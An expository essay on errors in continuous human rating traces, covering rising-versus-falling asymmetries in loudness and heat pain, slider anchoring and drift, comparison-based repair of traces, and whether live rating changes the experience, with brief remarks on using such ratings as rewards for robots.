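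The difference was much clearer in retrospective ratings. Another fifteen people heard rising and falling tones separately and rated each one's overall loudness after it ended. They rated the rising tones as louder, although each falling tone was a mirror image of a rising one. Susini and colleagues suggest that the level at the end dominates memory. This may not be the whole explanation, because *Some factors influencing loudness asymmetries between rising and falling-intensity stimuli* found the difference for pure tones at every pitch tested but not for broadband noise. Rising noise also ends at its loudest, so people should have rated it as louder too if memory for the ending were enough.

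### Rising and falling heat

Heat pain can differ depending on whether the temperature is rising or falling, even when it changes by only one degree. In *Onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia*, 74 people used a slider to rate heat on the forearm. The researchers set each person's lower temperature at a level that produced a rating of about 50 out of 100 after 30 seconds, and set the higher temperature one degree above it.

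In one test, the thermode stayed at the higher temperature for 5 seconds, dropped to the lower one for 5 seconds and then returned to the higher one for 20. In the comparison test, it stayed at the higher temperature for all 30 seconds. The temperature was the same in both tests for the last 20 seconds, but the ratings after the rise peaked about 13 points above those for constant heat at the same moment (95 percent interval, 9 to 17).

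The reverse pattern went from the lower temperature to the higher one and back. After the drop, people rated the lower temperature as less painful than when it had stayed constant. Once the researchers subtracted the ratings for constant heat, the two effects were about the same size.

Lag would have produced the opposite result. Right after a rise, a late rating would still reflect the lower temperature, so lag probably hides part of the effect. But the 13-point difference may be an overestimate. The researchers compared the highest point of each person's trace after the rise with the other trace at the same moment, so random fluctuations in the first trace would inflate the difference. This can't account for the whole effect, because the average curves over the last 20 seconds also differed.

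The ratings went up much less when the heat started at the lower temperature and then increased, with no drop beforehand. A correction based only on whether the temperature is rising or falling would therefore be wrong either for this kind of rise or for one that follows a drop.

Cecchi, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Predictive Dynamics of Human Pain Perception*, proposed an equation for such traces. If p is the pain and h is the temperature, and one prime means a rate of change and two primes mean the rate at which that rate changes, then

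p″ = αF(h) − βp′ + γ(h′ − λ)p

F(h) is the number of degrees above a pain threshold, or 0 below it. The first term makes pain build up in painful heat, and the second slows any change in pain. The third depends on how fast the temperature is changing, increasing pain when the temperature rises faster than λ and reducing it otherwise. This term is multiplied by the current pain, so pain can fall faster than it rises. A sudden drop in temperature has a strong effect on someone in severe pain, while an equally sudden rise has almost no effect on someone in little pain.

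Cecchi and colleagues compared this equation with a simpler one that describes an ordinary lag, with the same time constant in both directions. The full equation matched the ratings better in all but two cases, and its correlation with them averaged more than 0.9. It has five adjustable constants instead of three, but it still did better after a penalty for the extra ones. However, it had no clear advantage over the simpler equation in matching how fast the ratings moved.

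The constants also depended on the heat pattern. When Cecchi and colleagues fitted them to a simple pattern and used them to predict ratings of a more complicated one, the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.93 when they fitted the complicated pattern directly. *A central mechanism enhances pain perception of noxious thermal stimulus changes* later fitted the same equation to average ratings of heat that rose by one degree for five seconds and then dropped back. According to the equation, the gap would close if the temperature changed slowly enough, but neither study tested very slow ramps.

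### The experience, the judgment or the hand

The same gap between ratings on the way up and on the way down can have three causes. The experience itself may depend on the past. Skin and nerves adapt to heat, relief can make the remaining pain easier to bear, and a viewer may stay annoyed after a picture clears. Or the experience may be the same, but the rater compares it with the recent past, so a mediocre picture gets a 60 after a terrible one and a 40 after an excellent one. Or the rater may have reached the right judgment but is slow to move the dial or slider.

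Of the possible causes, a slow hand is the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat Fayn and colleagues' copying task with a number that rises and falls at the same speed as the stimulus. Any loop would then come mainly from reading the number and moving the hand. They could also have another group experience the same ramp without a slider and ask each person for a single rating at the halfway point. If people who reached it from above still gave different ratings from those who reached it from below, a slow hand couldn't be the reason.

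A changed experience is much harder to distinguish from a comparison with earlier moments, because both also affect a single rating. One solution is to ask for a match instead of a number. After hearing a tone grow quieter in the left ear, a listener could adjust a new tone in the right ear until the two seemed equally loud. If the fall in loudness had only made the listener choose lower numbers, it would affect the judgment of both tones and cancel out. If it had made the left tone sound quieter than it was, the listener would set the new tone too quiet.

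In a similar experiment, Schlauch played the final level of a falling tone to the other ear, and listeners rated it as loud as if there had been no fall. This suggests that decruitment involves a real change in hearing on one side, since a habit of giving lower and lower numbers should have carried over to the other ear. But decruitment was weaker when listeners had to do a distracting second task, so attention plays some part.

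With heat, the effect does carry over. *Onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia* cites an earlier experiment in which briefly raising and then lowering the temperature on one arm reduced the pain in the other. The skin alone can't explain this, but comparison still could, because a person can compare the pain in one arm with the pain in the other. Brain-imaging studies have linked the reduction to brainstem circuits that regulate pain, which makes it more likely that the experience itself changes.

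To test why earlier footage affects ratings, researchers could show the same short fragment after good footage, after bad footage and on its own, and give some viewers fixed examples of "Poor" and "Good" pictures just before they rate it. If the examples removed the difference between the ratings, viewers had probably been judging the fragment against the earlier footage. If the difference remained, lasting annoyance at the bad footage would be a more plausible explanation.

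When people rate their own feelings, hysteresis is a measurement error only if it comes from comparing the present with what came before or from moving the dial too slowly. If 46 °C really hurts less after 47 °C than after 45 °C, a trace with two different ratings for 46 °C is correct, and averaging them would make both wrong.

When people rate something outside themselves, though, a lingering mood can make the rating wrong. Suppose a robot drops a cup and then cleans up the pieces perfectly, but a rater who is still annoyed gives the cleaning a 30. That may accurately reflect the rater's mood, but it is too low a rating for the cleaning, and a reward model trained on it would learn to undervalue cleaning up.

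## Anchoring to the last dial position, and drift

A rating can depend on the past even when the rater's mood and judgment don't, because the slider stays where the rater last left it. Any dial or slider that holds its position records "no change" unless the rater makes the effort to move it, and this default is sometimes wrong.

Suppose a rater moves the slider only when it is at least 10 points away from what they feel, and then sets it to match the feeling exactly.

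| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 50 | 58 | 64 | 58 | 52 |
| Slider | 50 | 50 | 64 | 64 | 52 |

The feeling is 58 at two of these moments, but the slider shows 50 the first time and 64 the second. On a slow, steady ramp, this rater's slider would be 5 points too low on average going up and 5 points too high going down. That 10-point gap would remain at slower speeds, so it would register as hysteresis in the ramp test, although neither the feeling nor the judgment depends on direction.

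The dead zone also puts moments in the wrong order. Moment 2 felt better than moment 5 (58 against 52), but its rating is lower (50 against 52). If a robot improves gradually, the slider stays still until the improvement reaches 10 points and then jumps, so the whole improvement appears to come from whatever the robot did just before the jump.

A distracted rater also leaves the slider alone. In *People make mistakes*, Booth and Narayanan (2024) had people trace the violence in films with the arrow keys, and the software stored a value only when it changed. A long gap between stored values could mean that the rater's judgment was the same or that the rater had stopped paying attention. A survey experiment described in the market-research magazine Quirk's avoided this ambiguity by asking people to click the slider's handle if its starting position was already their answer. Raters of films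 or robots could similarly press a key now and then to confirm the current position, though they would have to remember to do so.

### Why anchoring looks like slowness

An anchored rater may also move the slider in the right direction but not far enough. A common way to describe this is partial adjustment:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + (1−a)·x(t)

Here x is the feeling, y is the slider's position, and a is the weight of the previous position. With a = 0, the slider immediately matches the feeling, and with a = 1, it never moves. Suppose a is 0.78, the computer records the position every half second, and the feeling jumps from 50 to 100. The next four recorded positions are 61, 70, 76 and 81.

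These are the same numbers that the lag model gives, once the dead time is over, for a rater with a time constant of about 2 seconds. In that model, if the feeling stays constant for Δ seconds, the distance between slider and feeling shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δ/T). Partial adjustment shrinks it by a factor of a at every sample, so the two models match when

a = e^(−Δ/T)

With Δ = 0.5 and T = 2, a is e^(−0.25), or 0.78. For the same rater, a would be 0.95 at ten samples a second and 0.61 at one. A large a is therefore not evidence of strong anchoring unless the sampling rate is taken into account, and even then a single trace isn't enough to tell whether the rater was anchored or merely slow.

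A slow rater eventually reaches the right position, while an anchored rater may stop short of it and be satisfied. Researchers can tell them apart by moving the slider without changing the experience. Suppose everyone's feelings about a clip match a rating of 50 throughout, but half the raters start with the slider at 20 and half at 80. If they are only slow, with a time constant of 2 seconds, the 60-point gap between the groups shrinks to less than half a point within ten seconds of their first movement. If they cover only 80 percent of the distance to 50, the groups settle at 44 and 56, and the 12-point gap remains.

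Random starting positions test for anchoring only at the beginning of a trace. To test later points, a computer could reset an on-screen slider to a random position and prompt the rater to put it back. Some raters would probably remember the old position and restore it without thinking about their feelings, which would hide any anchoring to it. Hiding the slider for a few seconds before the reset might help, but every reset also interrupts the film.

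### Evidence from survey sliders

Most of the evidence on starting positions comes from web surveys, where people use a slider to answer each question once. *Where Should I Start?* reports four such experiments, with 490 to 3,744 participants each. On 101-point scales, starting the slider at 25, 50, 75 or 100 made significantly more people answer with that number. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. Most rating traces use fine scales, like the 101-point ones.

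*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the handle's initial position affected answers, in two surveys of University of Trento students with 6,343 and 4,124 participants. People gave more round numbers when the slider displayed numbers. If film raters did the same, they would create a dead zone, because someone who moves only between 50, 60 and 70 can't report a change from 52 to 57.

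Moving the control seems to contribute to the effect. In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, Brucks and Levav (2026) ran six studies with more than 22,000 participants and found that people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point than people who clicked a button. The effect disappeared when people clicked directly on their desired position on the slider. They argue that dragging draws attention to each option along the way, which makes people more likely to choose an early one. If so, dials would have the same problem, since a hand turning a dial has to pass every value on the way.

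The survey results are a good reason to test for anchoring in continuous traces, but they can't show how large it is there, because the two tasks differ. Someone rating a film can correct the slider a second later, which a survey respondent can't do after moving on. The last position in a trace was also the rater's own judgment a moment ago, rather than an arbitrary starting point as in a survey. Feelings usually change little from one second to the next, so staying near that position is often sensible. But a person watching a film has less time to think than someone answering a survey, and may rely on the last position more.

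### The opening seconds

The researcher chooses where the slider starts. Listeners need time to judge the mood of a piece of music, and they leave the slider where it is until they have formed an opinion. If that position is neutral, the trace begins with several seconds of "neutral" ratings that nobody reported.

A delay in moving the slider from its starting position distorts the mean rating most in short clips. Suppose a listener enjoys a piece at 80 from the beginning but leaves the slider at 50 for eight seconds before moving it to 80. The mean rating is 72 for a 30-second clip and 79 for a three-minute one, although the listener liked both equally.

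A common starting point can also make raters seem to agree more than they do. If everybody starts at 50 and most people like the clip, most traces begin with a rise, so they correlate even if the raters disagree about everything later. This may have raised the agreement Isik and Vessel found, because their cursor always started in the middle. Researchers can discard the opening seconds or give each rater a random starting position. Randomising makes the raters' opening errors differ, so averaging can reduce them, but it doesn't make any single trace more accurate. When an agent's episode lasts only ten seconds, discarding the opening would leave almost nothing, so it makes more sense to have the rater start rating earlier.

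### Controls that return to the centre

A sprung joystick returns to neutral when the rater lets go, instead of staying at the last rating. Sharma, Castellini and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous, real-time emotion annotation*, chose one for an experiment in which thirty people rated eight videos. They argue that the spring lets people feel where the joystick is. Participants gave it an average usability score of 80 out of 100. But the instructions were to move the joystick only when the feeling changed, and a viewer who stays frightened for two minutes has to hold it against the spring the whole time.

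If the spring takes 20 percent off every deflection, a feeling of 90 is recorded as 82 and a feeling of 10 as 18. This is easier to correct than a pull toward the last position, because the centre never moves and a researcher can stretch the whole trace around it by a constant factor. The correction fails if the hand tires and the spring's effect grows. Sharma and colleagues didn't test a control that stays in place when released, so their results don't show how much the spring changed the ratings.

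When ratings are used as live rewards, a spring stops an agent from continuing to collect a high rating while the rater is distracted, but a distracted rater then looks like one who has judged the agent's behaviour to be mediocre.

### Tracking a green screen

Errors that build up slowly are harder to detect than errors at the start. A rater who gives one scene 60 at the beginning of a film and a similar scene 70 an hour later may have felt differently about the second scene or may have begun to use the scale differently. Such a change in how the rater uses the scale is called drift, and researchers can identify it only if they know what the rating should have been.

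Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018), in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations*, asked ten people to rate something a computer could measure: the intensity of a shade of green. (A later paper from the same group gives the number of people as nine.) They watched videos that showed only the colour and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match its intensity. The first video lasted 267 seconds and included stretches of constant colour. The second lasted 178 seconds, and the colour changed throughout.

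The task involves no emotion or opinion, but people still made many mistakes. In *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019) report that reaction times varied, people interpreted the scale differently, and they tended to overshoot when the colour changed quickly. People also moved the slider when the colour was constant. Their bias changed over time, so the same person might rate one stretch too high and another too low.

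Such drift could arise if a rater judges only how much the colour has changed and moves the slider by that amount, with a random error each time. If each error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the errors add up, and after n movements the slider's error has a standard deviation of 3√n points, or 15 points after 25 movements. Real raters probably do better because they sometimes notice that the slider is wrong. Booth and Narayanan (2024) suggest that when people move the slider while nothing is changing, they are correcting an earlier mistake.

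The raters agreed closely but still made these errors. Booth and Narayanan (2020), in *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing*, report that the average of the ten traces had a reliability of 0.97. If the raters' errors had been unrelated, the average should have correlated with the true intensity at about √0.97, or 0.98. Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan corrected for lag before averaging, and found a correlation of 0.97 for the second video but only 0.91 for the first. Many of the raters must have made some of the same errors on the first video.

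Part of this shared error may be harmless. A computer's number for the intensity of green doesn't match how intense the green looks, and the mismatch is probably similar for most people. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Booth and Narayanan, 2020) presents evidence that the raters' distortions can be modelled by monotonic functions, which stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others but preserve the order. A rank correlation ignores such distortions. For the first video it was 0.95, which is better than 0.91 but still means that some moments were in the wrong order.

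### Repairing a trace with comparisons

Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan's repair relies on the observations that people usually record rises and falls correctly even when the values are off, and that they are better at comparing things than at putting numbers on them. The method starts with the average trace and finds the stretches where it is nearly flat. Other people then see three of these stretches at a time and decide which of two is more like the third. After collecting many such answers, a program gives each stretch a value so that the values fit as many answers as possible. Finally, the method moves each flat stretch to its new value and adjusts the slopes between them to connect.

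For example, suppose the trace stays at 60, rises, and then stays at 80, but the comparisons imply values of 50 and 84. The first stretch moves down by 10 and the second moves up by 4. A point halfway up the slope, at 70, moves by the average of the two shifts, −3, to 67, which is halfway between the new levels.

Booth and colleagues compared the average trace with the true intensity before and after the repair.

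| Video | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correlation | 0.906 | 0.967 |
| First | Rank correlation | 0.946 | 0.939 |
| Second | Correlation | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| Second | Rank correlation | 0.969 | 0.987 |

In the first video, the comparisons made the distances between values more accurate but didn't improve their order. This is a little surprising for a method based on ordering, and it suggests that the average trace already had most of the order right.

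Mundnich and colleagues replaced the slider with comparisons. They took one frame per second from each video and asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two shades looked more like a third. The first video's 267 frames allow more than 9.4 million such questions, of which the workers answered about 47,000. The curve reconstructed from these answers correlated with the truth at 0.975, and its typical error was about 4 percent of the scale, compared with 7 percent for the averaged slider traces. For the second video, the comparisons were no more accurate than the best method of combining traces (0.971 against 0.975). Comparisons therefore seem to help most where the colour stays constant or briefly reaches extremes.

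At two cents an answer, the questions for the first video, which was less than five minutes of green, cost more than $900. The workers also saw only single frames, which are enough to judge a colour but not a joke or a robot's attempt to pick up a cup. The comparisons contain no information about where the scale begins or how wide it is, so Mundnich and colleagues had to stretch and shift their curve to fit the true values before they could calculate its error. Nobody could do this for a film whose true values are unknown.

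A simpler idea is to use only the direction of each person's movements. In *Trapezoidal Segment Sequencing*, Booth and Narayanan took a majority vote across the traces on whether the colour was rising, falling or constant at each moment, then used the result to find the flat stretches for the same repair. The correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.96 for the first video but stayed at 0.96 for the second, where the original repair had reached 0.99. Discarding the values before the repair apparently lost some useful information.

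### Violence in films and the top of the scale

In a 2024 paper, Booth and Narayanan tested a similar repair on ratings of a subjective quality, violence in films. They chose five Hollywood films, one for each level of the five-point violence scale used by Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents. They cut each film into clips of about ten minutes, and ten Mechanical Turk workers traced the violence in each clip on a bounded scale.

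The workers pushed their ratings close to the top of the scale in every film, however violent it was, even though the instructions reserved the top for "extreme" violence. Booth and Narayanan think a lack of training may partly explain this. The short clips may also have contributed, since a worker who sees only ten minutes of a comedy may give its one punch the highest rating.

This crowding hides both further increases in violence and differences between films. The average traces for two of the films also swung between the lowest and highest levels throughout.

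To repair the traces, Booth and Narayanan kept the workers who agreed most about the direction of change and extracted the stretches where violence stayed roughly constant. Other workers then watched pairs of these stretches, sometimes from different films, and chose the less violent one. After 20,000 comparisons, the peak violence in the repaired curves had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the official ratings, compared with 0.15 without the repair.

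This is a large improvement, but the evidence is weak. There were only five films, and a random ordering would reach 0.9 or more about 4 percent of the time. The ratings also apply to whole films, so they can't show whether the curve is right at any particular minute. In some clips, even the selected workers disagreed about when the violence rose and fell. The test also favours the repair, because the people who compared stretches could see a comedy next to *Rambo: Last Blood*, while the people who traced violence rated one clip at a time. Some of the gain may come from seeing different films together, and not from any advantage of ranking over rating.

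### Changes or levels

Some researchers conclude that the levels in a trace shouldn't be trusted at all. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2017) argue that emotions are relative by nature and that researchers should treat ratings as an order, not as quantities, so they recommend preference learning. Yannakakis (2021) extends this argument to collecting, processing and modeling ratings. Researchers who train agents sometimes apply the same idea by converting live feedback into preferences.

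RankTrace, the control without a top or bottom, came out of this work. In *RankTrace*, Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis (2017) used it to record people's tension in a horror game, then tested which features of the traces best predicted brief rises in skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The best predictor was the mean gradient, which is the net change over a stretch divided by its length. A rise from 40 to 70 over ten seconds has a mean gradient of 3 points a second, and so does a rise from 5 to 35. This result supports using changes in a trace rather than its levels, but the test favored changes, because brief rises in skin conductance are themselves responses to change. A slower bodily measure might have matched the levels better.

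*PAGAN* compared three rating tools and found that people agreed more when they used the unbounded one and when the researchers analysed changes instead of levels. However, people can agree and still be inaccurate, as the green videos showed. Some measures of agreement in direction can also be misleading. Booth and Narayanan's signed differential agreement compares two traces step by step. It adds 1 if both rise, both fall or both stay still, subtracts 1 otherwise, and divides the total by the number of steps. Two sliders that nobody touched would therefore get the highest possible score, 1. Suppose instead that two people rate different films and each moves the slider in only 10 percent of the steps, up or down with equal probability. They will match in about 81.5 percent of the steps, mostly because neither slider moved, and score 0.63.

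Changes in a rating are more accurate than its level when the rater drifts slowly, but less accurate when the rater's hand wobbles randomly. If a rater drifts upward by 10 points over ten minutes, the level is 10 points too high at the end, but the difference between two moments five seconds apart is wrong by less than 0.1. If the rater's hand wobbles by 3 points, each level is off by about 3 and each difference by about 4.2, because both levels contribute an error.

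Corrections also distort the differences between successive ratings. When a rater notices that the slider is 10 points too high and moves it down during an uneventful scene, the new rating is accurate, but the recorded drop doesn't reflect a change in the rater's opinion. An agent rewarded for changes in the rating would lose 10 points for something it did well.

Rewarding changes also leaves out how long a good or bad state lasts. If an agent's reward at each step is the change in the rating, the intermediate ratings cancel in the sum, and the undiscounted return is the last rating minus the first. The sequences 50, 80, 80, 80, 50 and 50, 50, 50, 80, 50 both give a return of 0, although the first contains three good moments and the second only one. If a patient's pain stays at 8 for an hour, every change is zero. Ranks have a similar limit, since they can show that one attempt was better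 than another but not whether either was good enough.

Researchers can keep the levels and make them more consistent by giving raters something to compare with. *Goldilocks*, a method for rating separate items on a continuous scale, keeps the items a person has already rated visible on the scale while they place the next one. A person watching a robot has no time to study earlier examples, but could look at a few between episodes. Booth and Narayanan also suggest including clips with known values among the comparisons, which would restore the scale that ranking loses.

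Researchers can also check the raters. *Knowing Your Annotator* introduces two one-minute tests with known right answers, one using pictures and one using sound. Raters take them with RankTrace before they rate anything subjective. Such a test can identify careless or confused raters, but someone who tracks a colour accurately for a minute may still drift during an hour of judging a robot.

To detect that drift, researchers could show the same clip of the robot at the start, middle and end of a session. If the clip's rating climbs steadily from 60 to 70, they could subtract 5 points from the ratings given halfway through and 10 from those at the end. But this correction would be a mistake if the rater had changed their mind for a good reason, such as learning how difficult the task was.

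## Whether rating changes the experience

Lag and anchoring make a trace differ from what the rater felt. Reactivity, in which rating changes the experience itself, is harder to notice because the trace can match the rater's feelings exactly, even though the rater would have felt something else without the slider.

Suppose a viewer moves a slider to show how sad a film makes her. The task could affect her in four ways. Checking the slider may divide her attention and make her miss part of a scene. Asking herself every few seconds how sad she is may strengthen or weaken the sadness, because she is paying closer attention to her feelings. After setting the slider to 80, she may feel committed to that rating and go on thinking of the story as sad when it turns comic. Or she may feel just what she would have felt anyway but remember it differently, because she has already judged every moment.

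Commitment resembles anchoring to the dial position, but a rater who is anchored has only left the slider in the wrong place. A committed rater would give the same answer if asked without the slider.

### Comparing raters with watchers

In the basic experiment, one group rates a film while watching it and another group only watches. Researchers can't ask the watchers what they feel during the film without turning them into raters. They can instead ask both groups for a judgment afterwards, or record something that requires no answer, such as the skin conductance and facial expressions that Winkler and Appel discuss. If the raters later describe the film as less sad than the watchers do, they may have felt less sad or may only remember it that way. Bodily measures don't rely on memory, but moving a hand and making decisions can also affect the body.

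People can also watch a film without rating it, then rate it during a replay. *The neural bases of amusement and sadness* (Goldin et al., 2005), a brain-imaging study, used this method. For amusing films, an analysis based on each person's later ratings found active brain regions that a simpler comparison between types of film had missed. The later ratings therefore seem to contain some information about the unrated viewing, although the jokes in the film could have caused both the brain activity and the ratings.

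Isik and Vessel had 25 raters and 25 watchers give a single judgment after each of thirty clips of how intense their aesthetic experience had been overall. The raters' answers were about 4 points lower than the watchers' on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064, 95 percent interval about 0 to 8 points).

This figure combines both viewings, although everybody rated live during the second one. If live rating had reduced enjoyment, the gap should have been larger at the first viewing, when only one group was rating. The estimated gap was instead roughly 3 points at the first viewing and 5 at the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.444). The raters may just have liked dance and landscapes a little less than the watchers did.

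### What a null result can rule out

Small experiments often miss real effects. With n people in each group and one score per person, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. The last column of the table gives this difference in points for an imaginary scale on which scores have a standard deviation of 15.

| People per group | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | In points |
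|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 | 16 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 3 |

Isik and Vessel's experiment was more sensitive than you would expect from the table's figure for 25 people per group, because each person judged thirty clips twice and averaging those judgments reduced the noise. The standard error of their 4-point gap was about 2 points, so they had a good chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Their result is strong evidence that using a dial doesn't ruin the experience of watching short clips, but it does not rule out a loss of 5 points.

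A more informative approach is to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether the whole interval is below that limit. Isik and Vessel's result would pass with a limit of 10 points and fail with a limit of 5. Even a very precise comparison can miss opposite effects in different people, as averaged dial curves can.

Fayn and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and colleagues as evidence that continuous rating doesn't appear to change experiences, as measured by retrospective ratings. Isik and Vessel's evidence is of the same kind, and both studies would miss an effect that had disappeared by the end of the film or that later judgments were too coarse to register.

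Agreement between live and later ratings is weaker evidence that rating leaves the experience unchanged. *Study of Interfaces for Time-Continuous Emotion Reporting* (Woodworth and Borst, 2024) mentions such agreement as reassurance that rating doesn't distract people too much. But if a film would normally produce a sadness of 80 and the rating task reduced it to 60, the rater would report 60 during the film and remember 60 afterwards, so the two ratings would agree perfectly.

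### Attention taken from the film

After the scene from *The Pursuit of Happyness*, Fayn and colleagues asked their raters three questions about how much the task had distracted them from the film. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median was 2 with one throttle, 2.67 with a mouse and 3 with two throttles. Fayn and colleagues describe the mouse as the most distracting, but the median for two throttles was higher. The differences were not significant, though groups of twenty were too small to detect any but large differences. For a longer film excerpt, the median was 2.17 with either one throttle or two.

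These answers compare one rating control with another, so they can't show how much attention people would have paid without rating. People may also find it hard to judge their own distraction, because someone who missed a glance between two characters doesn't know they missed it. A plot quiz given to both raters and people who only watched would test distraction more directly.

Rating is harder to ignore in virtual reality. A 360-degree video surrounds the viewer, so the display that shows the current rating has to cover part of the picture. Woodworth and Borst had 26 students watch four one-minute videos, each with a different display: a circle with four possible colours, a circle with blended colours, a cartoon face, and a pair of faces that showed arousal and pleasantness separately. Seventeen students chose the single face as the least distracting, and ten chose the pair as the most distracting.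 The pair was in the centre of the lower edge of the view, while the other displays were in a corner, so its position may have contributed to the distraction.

In another task, the students used each display to rate emotion words such as "angry" and "relaxed". Ratings took an average of 3.4 seconds with the four-colour circle and 4.7 seconds with the blended one. The students were doing nothing else, so someone watching a film would either take longer to rate or give the film less attention while rating.

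The displays also changed the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average arousal rating for "relaxed" was 2.7 with the blended circle and 4.5 with the single face. For "angry", the averages were 7.5 and 6.0. Woodworth and Borst conclude that the display affected how people perceived the emotion they were reporting. A simpler explanation is that a face already looks relaxed at a setting where the colour of a circle doesn't yet seem right. The students also controlled the circles with one hand and the faces with two. They were rating words, not their own feelings, so the difference is poor evidence that the display changed their experience, but it would still matter if the ratings were used as a reward.

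When ratings serve as rewards for an agent, the events a distracted rater misses may matter more than changes in the rater's mood. Someone who looks down at the slider as a robot drops a cup might not lower the rating.

### Attention turned toward feelings

Thinking about a feeling could plausibly make it stronger or weaker. *Attention and emotion* (Hutcherson, Goldin and colleagues, 2005) cites research linking attention to oneself with reports of stronger emotional arousal. It also cites research in which people who thought about the reasons for a choice were less satisfied with it afterwards.

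In a study of what happens during films, 28 women aged 18 to 21 watched nine two-minute clips while their brains were scanned. Two clips were comedy routines, two were sad scenes from *The Champ* and *Stepmom*, and five were neutral, with subjects such as cooking or sewing. Half of the women, chosen at random, rated their feelings as they watched, using a dial that ran from extreme sadness through neutral to extreme amusement. A row of lights beside the film showed the dial's current setting. The other half were told only to watch and respond naturally. Everyone then saw the clips again and used the dial to rate how they had felt the first time.

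The emotional clips activated several brain regions in the watchers, including the amygdala during sad scenes. Hutcherson and colleagues found no region where rating reduced activity. Average activity in the regions that had responded in the watchers also didn't differ significantly between the groups. Choosing the regions this way tends to exaggerate the watchers' response, which should make the raters' response look weaker by comparison. Finding no drop despite this bias is fairly good evidence that rating didn't strongly dampen the response, though the bias could also have hidden a modest increase.

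Rating did produce extra activity elsewhere. During amusing clips, these areas included the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and parts of the parietal cortex. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared the original watchers' first viewing with their second, when they also rated the film. Differences between people could affect the first comparison and familiarity with the film could affect the second, so their agreement makes it more likely that rating was the cause. But Hutcherson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the women were paying closer attention to their feelings or just switching between the film and the dial.

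The later ratings are less conclusive. For the amusing clips, the raters averaged 2.5 and the watchers 3.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published test result implies a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from about half a point higher for the raters to 2.3 points lower, so rating could have had no effect on their amusement or removed most of it. For the sad clips, the averages were almost identical (2.6 and 2.5).

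The raters' live and later traces correlated at 0.86 on average, which Hutcherson and colleagues take as a sign that people can report earlier feelings accurately. But these women had already rated the same clips and may have remembered where they had set the dial. The watchers had no live ratings to remember, so the same correlation can't be calculated for them.

Hutcherson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Taylor and colleagues in which rating did reduce an emotional response. People either rated still pictures or only viewed them. Rating reduced activity in an area that included parts of the amygdala and insula, and it lowered reported sadness but not other reported emotions. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that a film's story makes feelings easier to identify, so rating them takes less thought. Continuous rating may also interrupt people less than answering separately for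 each picture. It was unclear whether Taylor's participants were rating their own emotions or the emotional content of the pictures.

Researchers draw different advice from the same evidence. Hutcherson and colleagues support continuous rating in the scanner because the emotional response seemed intact. Jääskeläinen, Ahveninen and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Experience-Sampling Methods in Neuroimaging Studies With Movie and Narrative Stimuli*, cite the extra brain activity that rating causes as a reason to collect ratings after the scan, with the film replayed as a reminder. This activity contaminates a study of natural brain activity even if the feelings are unchanged, but it may not matter to someone who needs only the rating trace. Replays also take time, since each additional scale usually means showing the film again.

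Jääskeläinen and colleagues also discuss computer programs that identify basic emotions from brain activity, often well above chance, and consider these methods promising but still tentative. In principle, such a program could compare raters with people who only watch, without asking the watchers anything. It would need to be trained on people who weren't rating, since otherwise it might learn to recognise brain activity caused by using the dial.

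### Commitment to an earlier rating

Isik and Vessel did find one difference between raters and watchers, in how much people agreed on the overall judgments, again measured as each person's correlation with the rest of the group.

| Group | Dance, first viewing | Dance, second viewing | Landscapes, first viewing | Landscapes, second viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated at both viewings | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
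| Rated only at the second | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Agreement fell only among people who had rated the clips at the first viewing, and the difference between the two groups' trends was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Seeing the clips twice can't be the whole explanation, because the people who only watched the first time also saw them twice. Isik and Vessel suggest that people who rated twice had reflected more on the clips and developed more individual opinions, but they advise caution.

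The raters' second overall judgments resembled their first ones slightly less than the watchers' did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.66 for dance and 0.70 for landscapes among the raters, compared with 0.72 and 0.73 among the watchers. This counts against another possible explanation, that the raters formed personal opinions during the first viewing and stuck to them, because that should have made them more consistent than the watchers. Fatigue fits a little better. People who are tired of turning a dial may answer more carelessly, which would make them agree less both with each other and with their own earlier answers. But the differences in consistency are small, and this was one result among several comparisons.

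The experiment also had little chance of detecting commitment to earlier ratings within a clip, because thirty seconds of landscape rarely give anyone a reason to reverse an opinion. A better test would use a film in which a character seems cruel for an hour and then turns out to have been protecting someone. If raters still judged the character more harshly after the ending than people who only watched, they might be holding on to their earlier ratings. Similarly, a committed rater would be slow to credit a robot whose apparently pointless detour turns out to be the only safe route. Trainers who change their feedback as an agent improves are a different case, because their standard moves while the agent's behaviour may stay the same.

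### Memory and the later judgment

Live rating may affect how people combine the moments of an experience into one judgment. Ariely (1998) tested this with pain in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, using heat in one experiment and mechanical pressure in another, with intensities that followed different patterns over time. In both, people's later judgments depended mainly on the final intensity and on whether the pain had been rising or falling during the second half. Duration had little influence when the intensity was fairly constant but mattered when the intensity changed.

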